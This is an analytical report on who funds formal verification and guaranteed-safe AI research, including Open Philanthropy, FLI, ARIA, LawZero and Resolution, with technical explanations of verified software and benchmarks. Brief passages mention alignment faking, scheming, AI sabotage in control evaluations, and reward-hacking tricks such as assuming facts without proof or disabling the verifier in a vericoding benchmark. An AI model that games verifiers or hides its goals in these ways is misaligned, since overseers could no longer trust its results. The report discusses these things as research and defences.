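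Open Philanthropy has also funded academic research on adversarial robustness, including work led by Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon University. Researchers try to prevent small, deliberate changes to an input from causing a network to make errors. Kolter helped develop certified robustness, the kind of proof in the stop-sign example. A grant specifically for such proofs could count as direct funding, but a grant for robustness in general counts as adjacent, because most methods for making networks robust don't provide proofs.

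The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, founded by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, received much larger sums from Open Philanthropy, about $5.6m in 2016 to launch it and about $11.4m in 2021 to continue its work. Russell describes his goal as "provably beneficial" AI, but the proofs usually concern simplified models of how people and machines interact. In one such model, a robot is unsure whether an action would help its owner. It might estimate a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to the owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot lets the owner decide, and the owner always decides correctly, the action goes ahead only when it helps, so the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore has a reason to let its owner switch it off.

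This theorem has an important lesson for designers, but it assumes that the robot's goals match its owner's and that the owner makes no mistakes. It doesn't prove that any particular robot meets those conditions. The centre also studies many other questions, so its grants are adjacent to funding for research on safety guarantees.

LawZero is harder to classify. Yoshua Bengio, Safeguarded AI's scientific director from 2024, launched the nonprofit in June 2025 with about $30m from donors including Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. That total does not show how much each donor gave.

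LawZero wants to build a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts events without pursuing goals of its own. It could act as a guardrail for other AI systems by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the estimate exceeded a limit. This resembles ARIA's original gatekeeper, but a neural network would make the estimate. If the limit were 1% and the network estimated the risk at 0.5% when it was really 2%, the guardrail would let the action through. Bengio hopes such estimates will become more accurate as the system uses more computing power, and the broad definition of guaranteed safe AI allows this approach if the estimates approach a reliable bound. LawZero therefore seeks a kind of guarantee, but donors support its whole agenda, so their gifts count as adjacent.

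The largest single award covered here is the $14.5m that Open Philanthropy recommended in April 2022, nearly three times the NSF grant. According to its page *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, the money was for a group of alignment projects involving deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind today's language models. The stated purpose covers alignment in general, so the round as a whole counts as neither direct nor adjacent funding for safety guarantees, though individual projects might.

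| Recipient | Open Philanthropy's grant | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | $5m | Direct | The stated aim was to guarantee the safety of machine learning |
| National Academies | $309,441 | Adjacent | The research concerned safety-critical uses, without a stated aim of guarantees |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | About $17m in 2016 and 2021 | Adjacent | The centre has a broad agenda, and its proofs mostly concern idealised models |
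| LawZero | Part of about $30m from several donors | Adjacent | The nonprofit seeks bounds on risk as part of a wider agenda |
| Deep-learning alignment projects | $14.5m | Neither, as a whole | The round was for alignment research in general |

The $5m is a minimum for direct funding. Open Philanthropy's 2015 grant round with the Future of Life Institute, its 2025 call for proposals and any grants it has made as Coefficient Giving could all raise the total.

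## Why Open Philanthropy funded little of this work

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (early 2025) listed 21 areas of technical research it wanted to fund, none of which was formal verification. Staff expected to spend about $40m on the request over five months.

Open Philanthropy staff didn't explain why they funded little of this work, and they didn't discuss ARIA or Dalrymple's plan in the call or in the relevant hiring posts and updates. Any explanation is therefore an inference from what they funded, what they asked for and what they said about their own limits. They have also warned that most outsiders' guesses about why they turned something down are wrong.

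### What the 2025 call asked for

Applicants began with a 300-word description of their project. Staff expected to reply within two weeks and to decide on full proposals in about two months. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5m and could pay for computing time, a single project, a new academic's laboratory or a new organisation. Overheads, such as buildings and administration, could not exceed 10% of direct costs.

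These terms did not count against verification in particular. Most of ARIA's theory projects, for example, would have been small enough. The rules about subject matter were more important. Every project had to study large language models or produce insights that might plausibly transfer to them. Staff were open to ideas outside the 21 areas but prioritized ideas within them.

Staff marked their eight favourite areas with a star. Most of these involve experiments on language models, such as testing whether a model pretends to share its developers' aims during training. Staff marked three areas with a dagger to show that proposals would face a "high bar", and advised applicants to choose something else if they could. They added that the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and did not rank research by importance.

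In a group of research areas titled "Trust from first principles", Open Philanthropy staff observed that people trust nuclear power plants and rockets because of well-tested theories, not trial and error. They wanted similar theories for AI. Advocates of guaranteed safety make nearly the same argument, but the two areas in this group cover different research, on the probability of rare misbehaviour and the theory of how networks learn.

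### The closest topics to formal verification

Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the detailed guide to the 21 areas, never uses the term "formal verification". It does include some related topics.

The closest is a starred area on estimating how often a model will do something terrible when the behavior is too rare to find by sampling. Suppose a language model gives a catastrophic answer once in a billion times. A million tests would have only about a 0.1% chance of finding one. Researchers might instead look inside the network at a score that triggers the bad answer whenever it goes above 6. If the scores from 10,000 ordinary prompts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, researchers can estimate that about one score in a billion will be above 6.

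However, 10,000 ordinary prompts can't show that the bell curve still fits that far out. If an unusual kind of prompt pushes the score above 6 once in ten million prompts, the estimate is a hundred times too low. The method therefore estimates the risk but doesn't set an upper limit on it. Staff also noted that Wu and Hilton, who had defined the problem, got better results by sampling mainly the inputs most likely to cause trouble.

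Proofs come up in the area on toy models, which are small networks that researchers build to study one feature of larger ones. For example, if a network takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and returns the largest, someone who doesn't know how it works has to check all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs to prove that it is always right. Understanding how the network compares numbers may allow a much shorter proof that still covers every input. Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to test whether better understanding leads to shorter proofs, as Gross and colleagues had suggested. Researchers would use the length of a proof to measure how well they understand the network, rather than use the proof itself to keep a system safe.

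Staff also invited theorists to explain why networks perform so much better in practice than the worst-case guarantees of learning theory suggest. They warned applicants to take account of the no-free-lunch theorem, which shows that no learning method beats any other when averaged over every possible pattern in the data, so theorists have to explain what is special about real data. Staff also wanted them to check that their claims usually hold for real networks.

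### How typical proposals would have fared

The table shows where five kinds of proposal might have fitted. These placements are inferences from Open Philanthropy's criteria, not judgements it published.

| Proposal | Closest area in the call | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the chance of a rare harmful answer from a language model | Estimating rare misbehaviour (starred) | Strong fit |
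| Test whether understanding a toy network shortens proofs about it | Toy models | Good fit if the network resembles a language model in some useful way |
| Prove that a drone's small neural controller is safe | None | Weak, unless the method could transfer to language models |
| Use AI to write security software with machine-checked proofs | Control evaluations (starred) | Uncertain, because staff preferred problems that ordinary security cannot solve |
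| Build a gatekeeper with a world model, as ARIA first planned | New moonshots (dagger) | High bar, with staff who might not be able to judge it |

Many of the researchers Open Philanthropy had supported through NSF would have found the language-model rule hard to meet, since most of them worked on vehicles, robots or power systems. A team could have argued that its mathematics would transfer to language models, but few verification methods had worked on anything near that size.

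Verified software was a poor fit for a different reason. In a control evaluation, one team tries to get useful work out of an AI that may try to sabotage it, while another team plays the saboteur. A verified barrier around the AI could be part of the defence, but staff were most interested in cases where standard security measures aren't enough and the defenders have to rely on oversight by people or other AI systems. In the area on misbehaving models, they also cared more about accidental failures than about deliberate attacks, which are the main concern of ARIA's cybersecurity work.

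A proposal for a gatekeeper would have belonged under "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence". Applicants had to show how their plan would deal with scheming, in which an AI hides its real goals until it can act on them. The proposal could have answered this well, because a gatekeeper checks the AI's output whatever the AI's goals are. It would have had more trouble meeting the requirement that the central problems be tractable and offer some real-world feedback. Staff also preferred ideas that might match today's language models in computing efficiency.

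Open Philanthropy's grantmakers wrote that this area had "failed to make clear progress" and that they "may lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals". Even so, they were willing to consider planning grants for three or six months, much like those ARIA offered for its machine-learning award. A verification team could have received one to develop its idea, but it would then have had to convince grantmakers who doubted both the field and their own ability to assess it.

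### Doubts about tractability

The remarks about moonshots are the best evidence that Open Philanthropy thought such work unlikely to succeed. Staff said something similar about designing more transparent networks, which they considered more appealing than tractable. They also thought it made more sense, wherever possible, to study today's language models through experiments "than by doing math or theorizing". Someone with these views is unlikely to expect much from a mathematical model of the world that must be accurate enough to certify an advanced AI.

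But none of these remarks is about formal verification. Staff accepted that experiments can't answer some questions, such as those that depend on searching all possible inputs. They also expected many current safety techniques to fail for systems much more intelligent than people, and wanted theory that would let developers estimate how far to trust such a system. Their 2025 grants included theoretical work. Longterm Wiki's *The University of Texas at Austin* reproduces the description of a $1.65m grant for Scott Aaronson's research on AI safety and computational complexity, the study of how much computation different problems need.

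When Open Philanthropy (2025) posted the guide on the Alignment Forum and asked for feedback, the first commenter regretted that so little of it covered how to make an AI do what its developers intend. The commenter wanted more work on training methods and on combining several safety techniques in one system, and expected little from the moonshots. The commenter did not suggest formal verification, so Open Philanthropy's staff were not alone in favoring other work.

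Other critics argue that Open Philanthropy underfunds theory. They say its strategy depends on using moderately capable AI to help solve alignment, but people will need theory to ask the right question and recognise a safe answer. They suspect that staff favour experiments partly because the results are easier to judge. Staff in effect replied in a footnote to the call, where they suggested that AI assistants could speed up the theory itself. Critics would answer that this assumes people can check what the assistants produce.

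Doubts about tractability therefore probably explain why staff didn't support a large world-modelling project. They are a weaker reason to ignore narrow software verification, which had already worked on real machines.

### Too few grantmakers

Ajeya Cotra began making technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy in November 2022. For much of 2023 she was the only person there who worked mainly on them, and she put off open calls because she couldn't have kept up with the applications. In *New roles on my team*, her hiring post from that autumn, she described the technical team's job as deciding which research would help most and using grants to build up those fields. One person would have struggled to do that for language models alone, and funding guaranteed-safe AI would also have meant learning about theorem provers, control theory and category theory.

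Some months before the 2025 call, Peter Favaloro wrote that technical grants had been "too bottlenecked by our grantmaking capacity" for a year or two. He was setting up a new technical grantmaking team, had hired some junior grantmakers, and planned to look for more.

The shortage of grantmakers continued as the budget grew. The May 2026 post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, apparently by Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's AI governance work, invited people to apply for jobs there. He expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30m in the first year.

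That figure gives a rough idea of how much other grantmaking a person gives up to investigate an unfamiliar subject. Someone who directs $30m over about 240 working days averages $125,000 a day. In ten days spent learning enough about verification to assess a $300,000 grant, the same person could have directed $1.25m elsewhere. Small grants in a technical field that nobody on the team knows are therefore the hardest to justify, even if the research is good.

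Understaffing alone would have reduced grants of every kind, including those for experiments on language models. It can explain the particular shortage of verification grants only if the admitted bias towards familiar subjects also played a part. The team's backgrounds are consistent with this explanation. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, an advertisement for fellowships on the technical team, programme officer Max Nadeau had researched the robustness and interpretability of machine learning, and his colleague Jake Mendel had been a research scientist at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models. The short biographies don't mention formal methods, though robustness research sometimes involves proofs about neural networks.

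Lack of expertise was an obstacle for Open Philanthropy, but not an absolute limit. One commenter on the 2026 post pointed out that another funder, SFF, hires temporary grantmakers who investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars. Muehlhauser replied that SFF responds to applications, whereas his team increasingly spends its time working out what is missing and finding people to start it. But Open Philanthropy had got around the problem in 2023 by letting NSF organise the expert review, and it could have done so again.

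Lack of money is a much less plausible explanation. Staff said in the 2025 call that they could spend substantially more than $40m if they received enough good applications, and Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reported that its total giving rose by more than 50% in 2025.

### Public money for the same work

A philanthropist who wants each dollar to make the most difference will look for neglected problems. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes the aim as progress on "the most important and neglected problems". Once ARIA had committed £59m to guaranteed safety, another $1m would have mattered less there than in a field with almost no funding. For this reason, Open Philanthropy could reasonably have left the subject to ARIA, even if the two had never discussed it.

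ARIA's funding is probably not the main explanation, because Open Philanthropy had made few direct grants even before Dalrymple published his programme thesis in 2024. Its largest known direct grant dates from April 2023. ARIA's money could have discouraged only later grants.

In the 2025 call, staff also listed other funders for applicants to consider, including three schemes run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Schmidt Sciences, the Center for AI Safety and the Foresight Institute. They did not list ARIA. If they had been relying on ARIA to support verification, they would have had an obvious reason to list it, especially as ARIA issued its own calls in February and April that year. The omission is weak evidence that they were not relying on ARIA, because the list was only for reference and staff invited other funders to ask to be added.

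Open Philanthropy has not generally avoided subjects that receive public money. It supported a government programme directly with its $5m for NSF. In 2026 Coefficient Giving made a very large grant to a new nonprofit whose founders included members of the AI Security Institute's alignment team, which had run the publicly funded Alignment Project. In both cases public money seems to have helped Open Philanthropy find people to support.

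### Researchers who already had public funders

Many specialists in formal methods work at universities and know how to apply to NSF, DARPA or their national research councils. Open Philanthropy may have thought its money would do more for AI safety researchers who had no such options. Unlike the argument about ARIA, this explanation could apply to the years well before 2024, when nobody had a dedicated programme for guaranteed safety.

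This explanation also fits the NSF grant. Open Philanthropy only needed to persuade an existing research community to work on learned components, rather than create a new one, and NSF already had the contacts and reviewers.

Academics' access to public money didn't stop Open Philanthropy from funding them. Its 2025 call offered start-up funding for new faculty and allowed graduate students to apply. Aaronson and Zico Kolter both received support as university professors. An academic with a grant to verify aircraft software may still need separate money to work on advanced AI, since public funders choose topics for their own reasons.

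The 10% limit on overheads may have put off some universities that usually charge more. Open Philanthropy offered to structure some grants as gifts when the university waived overheads for donations, so the limit did not always rule out an award. The limit also applied equally to every subject, so there is no reason to think it deterred verification researchers more than others.

This explanation has the least direct support. No staff member is known to have given it as a reason, and the call was designed partly to attract the kind of researcher who would be excluded if the explanation were true.

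### Too few strong applications

In the same comment about capacity, Favaloro said his team had looked for opportunities it was missing and had been "somewhat surprised" by how few excellent projects were ready to fund. Muehlhauser similarly wrote in 2026 that many important gaps had attracted no good applications, so his teams had shifted towards finding founders and helping them start new projects. They had closed one call for proposals because they didn't have the staff to run it as well.

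These comments cover AI safety in general, and staff didn't say in them how many verification researchers applied or how good their proposals were. ARIA funded more theory and cybersecurity projects than it had planned, which suggests that the supply wasn't negligible. But it chose them from applicants who had responded to a detailed request for exactly this work, and some of those researchers might never have thought of applying to an AI safety philanthropy.

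Applications depend heavily on what a funder asks for. The public database listed about $28m of technical AI safety grants for roughly the first ten months of 2024. Judging mainly by the grants' titles, about two-thirds of the money went to evaluations and benchmarks, for which Open Philanthropy had issued a call. The database was incomplete, so that share may be wrong. The call gave researchers who build benchmarks a reason to apply that year that researchers who prove theorems about software lacked.

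The shortage of verification proposals, if there was one, could therefore be a result of Open Philanthropy's priorities as well as a cause of its small number of grants. Staff described the 2025 call as partly an experiment to measure demand. A sentence inviting verification proposals would have been an easy way to test demand for this work, but the call didn't include one.

Even a strong application could have failed for reasons unrelated to quality. Muehlhauser explained that a group his team respects may lack funding because it wants other donors, staff looked at it too recently, or it is still waiting its turn. He also gave one reason that does concern the value of the work, which is that the group's next project falls below the team's standard for impact.

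### Larger grants for mathematical safety research in 2026

Funding has since grown sharply. Coefficient Giving committed $168m to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351m in 2025, and in September 2026 it expected to commit more than $1bn by the end of the year. In August 2026 alone it committed $352m, slightly more than in all of 2025. It still considered staff time its main constraint.

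The largest technical grant went to Resolution, a nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the AI Security Institute. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reported the grant in July, about a month after Resolution's launch. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108m is the base sum, and the other $52m depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the group needs. Six weeks passed between the first conversation and confirmation.

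Resolution wants stronger reasons to trust an AI than tests alone can give. One of its aims is an asymptotic guarantee, which shows that a method of training becomes acceptably safe as some quantity, such as the amount of data, grows large enough. For example, a theorem might show that after n training examples the chance of unsafe behaviour is at most

**0.1% + 10/√n**

The limit is 1.1% with a million examples and 0.2% with 100 million, and it approaches 0.1% as n increases. But an asymptotic theorem may not give the number 10, and then developers know that the risk will fall but not how much data is enough.

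The founders say they are "not aiming to prove such guarantees for neural networks". Resolution explains that they would instead prove theorems under assumptions about training and use experiments to bring real training closer to those assumptions. This work is more theoretical than most of the 2025 call, but it isn't formal verification, and given the wider agenda, the grant counts as adjacent funding.

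Coefficient Giving also approved $10m to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields medallist, set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It decided 12 days after the first conversation. Hemmadi (2026) reports that the institute will develop "precise, robust, and reusable methods" for quantifying AI risks. Some of those methods might produce guarantees, but quantifying a risk does not prove a limit on it, so this grant also counts as adjacent for now.

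These grants suggest that the funder had been waiting for strong teams rather than rejecting mathematical approaches to safety. Resolution's founders wrote that no large organisation for alignment theory existed before theirs, and when a well-known researcher proposed one, funding came quickly. AI had also become much better at mathematics since the 2025 call, which gave funders a new reason to expect progress from theory.

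Neither grant shows that Coefficient Giving has become more interested in world models, proof certificates or verified software. Its September post also describes more than $70m for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, and $68m for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI. Verification researchers may still benefit indirectly, because Resolution's base sum includes a small budget for funding outside alignment research.

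## The Future of Life Institute and allied donors

In 2015, eight years before its grant to the National Science Foundation, Open Philanthropy contributed to a Future of Life Institute (FLI) grant round that paid for several verification projects. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, has since become a leading advocate of provably safe AI, but his advocacy doesn't show that FLI has spent much on it.

### The 2015 grant round

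The grant round grew out of a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), was the conference's only funder. The conference produced an open letter and a list of research priorities, and led Elon Musk to commit $10m for research. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. According to FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), about 300 researchers asked for a total of $105m, and 37 teams received awards.

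FLI gives different totals for those awards. The annual report puts them at $7.1m, but the individual grants it lists add up to about $6.7m, and a later FLI page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5m. FLI spent only $2.9m in 2015, about 89% of it on these grants, and most of the payments were first instalments for projects lasting two or three years. FLI announced in *$11M AI safety research program launched* that it planned to spend the remaining $4m on the areas that looked most promising.

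The table shows the projects that bear most closely on proofs and guarantees.

| Researcher | Award | Planned work | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stefano Ermon, Stanford | $250,000 | Reasoning about probabilities with certificates of accuracy | Direct |
| André Platzer, Carnegie Mellon | $200,000 | Faster verification of AI in cars, aircraft and robots | Direct |
| Alex Aiken, Stanford | $100,813 | Proofs that AI software follows the laws of probability | Direct |
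| Ramana Kumar, Cambridge | $36,750 | Formal reasoning for AI systems that modify themselves | Direct |
| Benja Fallenstein, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $250,000 | Toy models and formal foundations for alignment | Adjacent |
| Bas Steunebrink, IDSIA | $196,650 | Testing self-improving AI through experience instead of proof | Neither |

The four direct grants total $587,563, or about 9% of the $6.7m. Ermon's is the least certain to count as direct, and without it the share falls to 5%. He wanted software that would, for example, estimate a 2% chance that a pedestrian will cross the road and certify that the exact answer under the same model lies between 1% and 3%. The guarantee would cover the calculation, so it would help only if the model of the pedestrian were right.

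FLI also funded approaches other than proof. In his summary, Steunebrink called the usual proof-based method paradoxical and unrealistic, "thus not proving much at all", and he received almost as much as Platzer. The largest award, $1.5m, went to Nick Bostrom at Oxford for a centre to study AI strategy.

It is unclear how much of Open Philanthropy's money reached the verification projects. If it covered an equal share of every grant, they received about $104,000 of it. But in its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), Open Philanthropy estimated that about eight projects, which it did not name, would not have been funded without its contribution. The figure could therefore be anything from nothing to the full $587,563. Even the full amount would add only about 12% to the $5m minimum for its direct funding.

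### Verification as a research priority

FLI's research priorities gave verification more prominence than its grants did. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) divided the computer science of robust AI into four areas and put verification first, followed by validity (whether the formal requirements are the right ones), security and human control. Verification also came first in the paper's discussion of long-term research.

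Russell and colleagues wrote the typical theorem about a verified system as "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". The assumptions and requirements correspond to the world model and specification in the later definition of guaranteed safe AI. They acknowledged that either could fail. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that must collect as much dirt as possible can meet its requirement by repeatedly emptying its dust container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. A proof that the robot met this requirement would not have revealed that the requirement should have been a clean floor.

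They also described a problem with self-improving AI, which Ramana Kumar received a small grant to work on. Suppose an AI is to replace itself with a new version that takes only actions it can prove safe. Before switching, the AI must establish that the new version's proofs can be trusted, because an inconsistent proof system can prove anything, including that a dangerous action is safe. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent, sufficiently strong proof system can prove its own consistency. If both versions use the same system, the old one can't justify the switch by proving that the system is consistent. Researchers had proposed partial solutions on paper, and Kumar planned to build a toy model of AI systems that used them.

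Daniel Dewey, who co-wrote the priorities, helped FLI run the grant round and then became Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk. Open Philanthropy therefore had a staff member who knew the case for verification well, at least at that time.

### Learning to drive within a proof

Platzer had developed KeYmaera, a program for proving the safety of machines that combine computer decisions with physical motion. He had used it to analyse ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, but the work took considerable effort. FLI paid him to make such proofs faster. In the first year, his team released the source code of a new version, KeYmaera X, and improved it after watching students use it, according to Revathi Kumar's *AI Researcher Andre Platzer* (2016).

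The grant also supported research on machines that learn by trial and error. A safety proof often covers several possible actions without showing which one works best. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer let a learning system experiment to find the best one, but only among actions that engineers had proved safe.

The proof depends on a model of the physics, so a monitor checks after each action whether the model still fits. Suppose the model allows a car to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared or to coast. If the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, one second later it should either have reached 12 metres per second and covered 11 metres, or still be at 10 metres per second and have covered 10. A reading of 11 metres per second would match neither case, so the model must be missing something, such as a headwind.

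As long as the readings match the model, the system can choose only actions proven safe. Fulton and Platzer proved that it then stays safe both during training and afterwards. When the readings don't match, the system may try any action, because the proof no longer shows which ones are safe. In a modified version, it instead tries to return to conditions the model covers.

They tested the method on a simulated car following another car. 5% of the time, they shifted the cars' relative position slightly at random so that the model would sometimes be wrong. The table shows the results from each of 12,848 starting positions after 100,000 training steps.

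| Result | Learning with the proof | Ordinary learning |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 5 | 10,561 |
| Braked too often and lost the car ahead | 12,359 | 2,242 |
| Followed the car ahead safely | 484 | 45 |

The proof prevented nearly all the crashes, even though the model was sometimes wrong. But the car still failed to do its job from 96% of the starting positions. Skeptics raise this problem about cautious models, although here it was partly due to the learning method. Fulton and Platzer used a very simple one and called their experiments preliminary.

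### A proof about the software that trains a network

In *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017) proved that a program for training neural networks was correct. They credit an FLI grant by number but do not name the project. The work closely matches Aiken's proposal, but Percy Liang had his own $255,160 FLI grant, so either grant may have funded it.

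Bugs in machine learning software are unusually hard to notice because when a network learns badly, the cause could be a programming error, noisy data or a poor choice of model. Selsam and colleagues therefore wrote their program, Certigrad, in the proof assistant Lean and proved a theorem about it.

Training uses a gradient, which shows how a small change in each learned number would affect the network's error. When a network makes random choices, the software can only estimate the gradient from samples. The main theorem states that these estimates are right on average:

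**average of the program's estimates = true gradient of the average error**

A smaller example in the paper shows how a proof can catch a bug. The gradient of log(1 + eˣ) is eˣ/(1 + eˣ), but suppose a programmer writes 1/(1 + eˣ). Testing the program at x = 0 would not reveal the bug, because both formulas give 0.5. At x = 2, the correct answer is about 0.88, but the program returns about 0.12. To prove the program correct in Lean, someone would have to show that the two formulas are equal for every x. They can't, and the failed step displays the formula the program should have used.

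Writing the proof for Certigrad exposed missing conditions in the specification and two errors in a short piece of code meant to speed up the program. The finished program trained a small network on images of handwritten digits as well as Google's TensorFlow did, and took only 7% longer per pass through the data.

Certigrad's guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and the system uses an unverified library to multiply matrices. The theorem also covers only the training software, so a network that Certigrad trains correctly can still behave dangerously. Verified training software would remove one source of error from AI development, but it would fall far short of the guarantees Tegmark now advocates.

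### Later money and advocacy

In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a donation to FLI that Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* values at $665.8m. The same page lists a $25m grant programme from that year. Longterm Wiki compiles its figures from other sources, so they are best treated as approximate. The donation was about a hundred times the size of the 2015 awards, so FLI could have paid for far more verification than it did in 2015. But these figures don't show how much FLI awarded for proofs. FLI did fund adjacent work at LawZero, as did Tallinn and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences.

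FLI has also campaigned publicly for a pause in AI development. The Decoder's *In their quest for AGI safety, researchers are turning to mathematical proof* describes Tegmark as one of the initiators of the March 2023 letter that called for a pause of at least six months. By Longterm Wiki's count, more than 33,000 people signed it. Tegmark and Omohundro published their paper on provable safety later that year. A pause would give verification researchers more time, but calling for one doesn't fund their work.

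### The Beneficial AI Foundation

Tegmark also works with the Beneficial AI Foundation, which develops verification tools itself. It is separate from Beneficial AI Research, a start-up that Omohundro founded. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described the foundation's work as open-source AI tools for writing verified code and a framework that helps people collaborate on proofs. He compared the framework to Blueprint, which mathematicians use to divide a long proof into many smaller statements and show which depend on which, so that different people can prove them at the same time. A project as large as verifying the messaging app Signal needs this kind of division of labour.

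Eight of the 13 people who wrote the foundation's best-known paper worked there, including Quinn Dougherty, who wrote the newsletter on guaranteed safe AI. Tegmark and the other four were at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. These affiliations show that the foundation employs or supports a substantial research team, but not what the team costs or whether FLI pays for any of it. Tegmark's role in both organisations is not evidence of a grant from one to the other.

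### A benchmark for verified code

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of test problems for AI systems that write verified software. In vericoding, the AI receives a formal specification and has to produce a program together with a proof that the program meets it. By contrast, "vibe coding" means describing a program in ordinary language and accepting code that may contain bugs.

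For example, the specification might ask for the largest number in a non-empty list. The result must appear in the list, and no number in the list may be larger. An AI could write a program that goes through the list and remembers the largest number so far. To prove that this works, it would also write a loop invariant, a statement that stays true throughout:

**after checking the first i numbers, m is the largest of them**

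The verifier checks that the statement is true at the start, when i = 1 and m is the first number, and that it stays true each time the program looks at one more number. At the end of the list, the statement therefore means that m is the largest number in the whole list, as the specification requires. Programs with several loops or complicated data need much less obvious invariants, and finding them is often the hard part.

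The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in three languages. Bursuc and colleagues tested general-purpose language models on them without any special training.

| Language | Specifications | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Rust, with the verifier Verus | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

The problems differ between languages, so these rates don't measure the languages alone. Dafny also uses an automatic solver for many routine steps, whereas a Lean proof usually has to spell out more of them.

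About half the specifications, 6,174, were new, which matters because a model may have seen the solutions to older problems during training. Adding a description in ordinary language did not significantly improve the results, which suggests that the formal specifications already contained the information the models needed. The benchmark doesn't test whether a specification matches what a user wants.

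The documentation for *A Benchmark For Vericoding* lists a separate folder of specifications that do not compile. The researchers kept them so that others could repair them or use them in experiments. Chiosa, Bursuc and colleagues (2026) later published the paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

Outsiders have begun to extend the benchmark. In *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark*, a member of a programming forum reports translating 26 of the Dafny problems into SPARK, a language for high-reliability software. A 30-billion-parameter model running on a desktop computer with one graphics card solved 25 of them. This suggests that writing simple verified programs no longer requires a large company's computers, but it is one person's report on a small set of problems, and the Dafny versions may have been in the model's training data.

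The contributor also had to guard against false successes. A program can appear to pass by telling the verifier to assume a fact without proof or by switching verification off. The new test rejects both tricks. It also rejects any answer for which the verifier made no checks at all, a mistake the contributor admits making once. A proof checker is a strong defence against reward hacking only if the surrounding test confirms that it checked the right thing.

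### How these donors choose

FLI needed few staff to choose its grants in 2015. Its leaders were mostly unpaid volunteers, and 16 reviewers assessed the proposals. According to Communications of the ACM, applicants first submitted 300 to 1,000 words, and FLI gave priority to research that would still be useful if AI became far more capable. It also accepted work on near-term problems that could be a first step. These criteria suited verification researchers, who could propose proofs about cars or aircraft without claiming that their methods would work on a superintelligence.

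Panels of outside experts can assess subjects that a foundation's own staff don't know, as can the temporary grantmakers at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Tallinn's main vehicle for giving. Musk used no such process when he made his original commitment. He said he acted because so many leading AI researchers had said that safety was important.

Some evidence suggests that FLI's panel supported work that Open Philanthropy would have declined. Looking back in 2017, Open Philanthropy judged four projects especially likely to help the field grow and identified nine more that it might have funded itself. It thought it would probably have rejected the six projects on policy and strategy. It did not say which group the verification projects belonged to, so it is unclear whether only FLI would have funded them.

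Open Philanthropy also influenced the panel through Dario Amodei, then one of its scientific advisors and now the head of Anthropic. As a panel member, he argued for 11 proposals that seemed likely to fail in the first round. Ten advanced, and four received grants. A reviewer who strongly supports an unusual idea can thus keep it under consideration, whereas at a small foundation it may never reach anyone who understands it.

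But the method had drawbacks. Open Philanthropy became more concerned that some researchers would describe their existing work as AI safety and carry on as before. Verification carries this risk because a proof about a car's controller can be good engineering and still have little bearing on advanced AI. FLI had also reduced the average grant to support more teams. Many of the three-year projects had budgets of around $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy thought would not cover one graduate student. At $60,000 a year, Kumar's grant would have lasted about seven months.

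## Small nonprofits between formal methods and AI safety

Several small nonprofits try to turn formal methods into tools for AI safety. Each has fewer than about twenty staff, and most depend on grants from more than one funder. Their budgets are small compared with ARIA's £59m. People move between these nonprofits, ARIA's projects and new companies.

### Atlas Computing and its spin-outs

Evan Miyazono worked with David Dalrymple at Protocol Labs, the company behind Filecoin, before becoming chief executive of Atlas Computing. The nonprofit started in October 2023 with nearly $1m, mainly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Protocol Labs. It launched with two employees, no office and no money from ARIA. Miyazono wanted to build tools that would be useful even if Dalrymple's programme failed, and that would make its results easier to adopt if it succeeded.

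Atlas began with two projects. One was to use AI to help people write formal specifications. The other was a competition to predict whether chemicals are toxic, modelled on the protein-structure prediction contest CASP. Miyazono hoped the competition would show that a precise specification language can describe living things, which skeptics of guaranteed safety doubt. He didn't mention the competition in four newsletters between March 2025 and February 2026.

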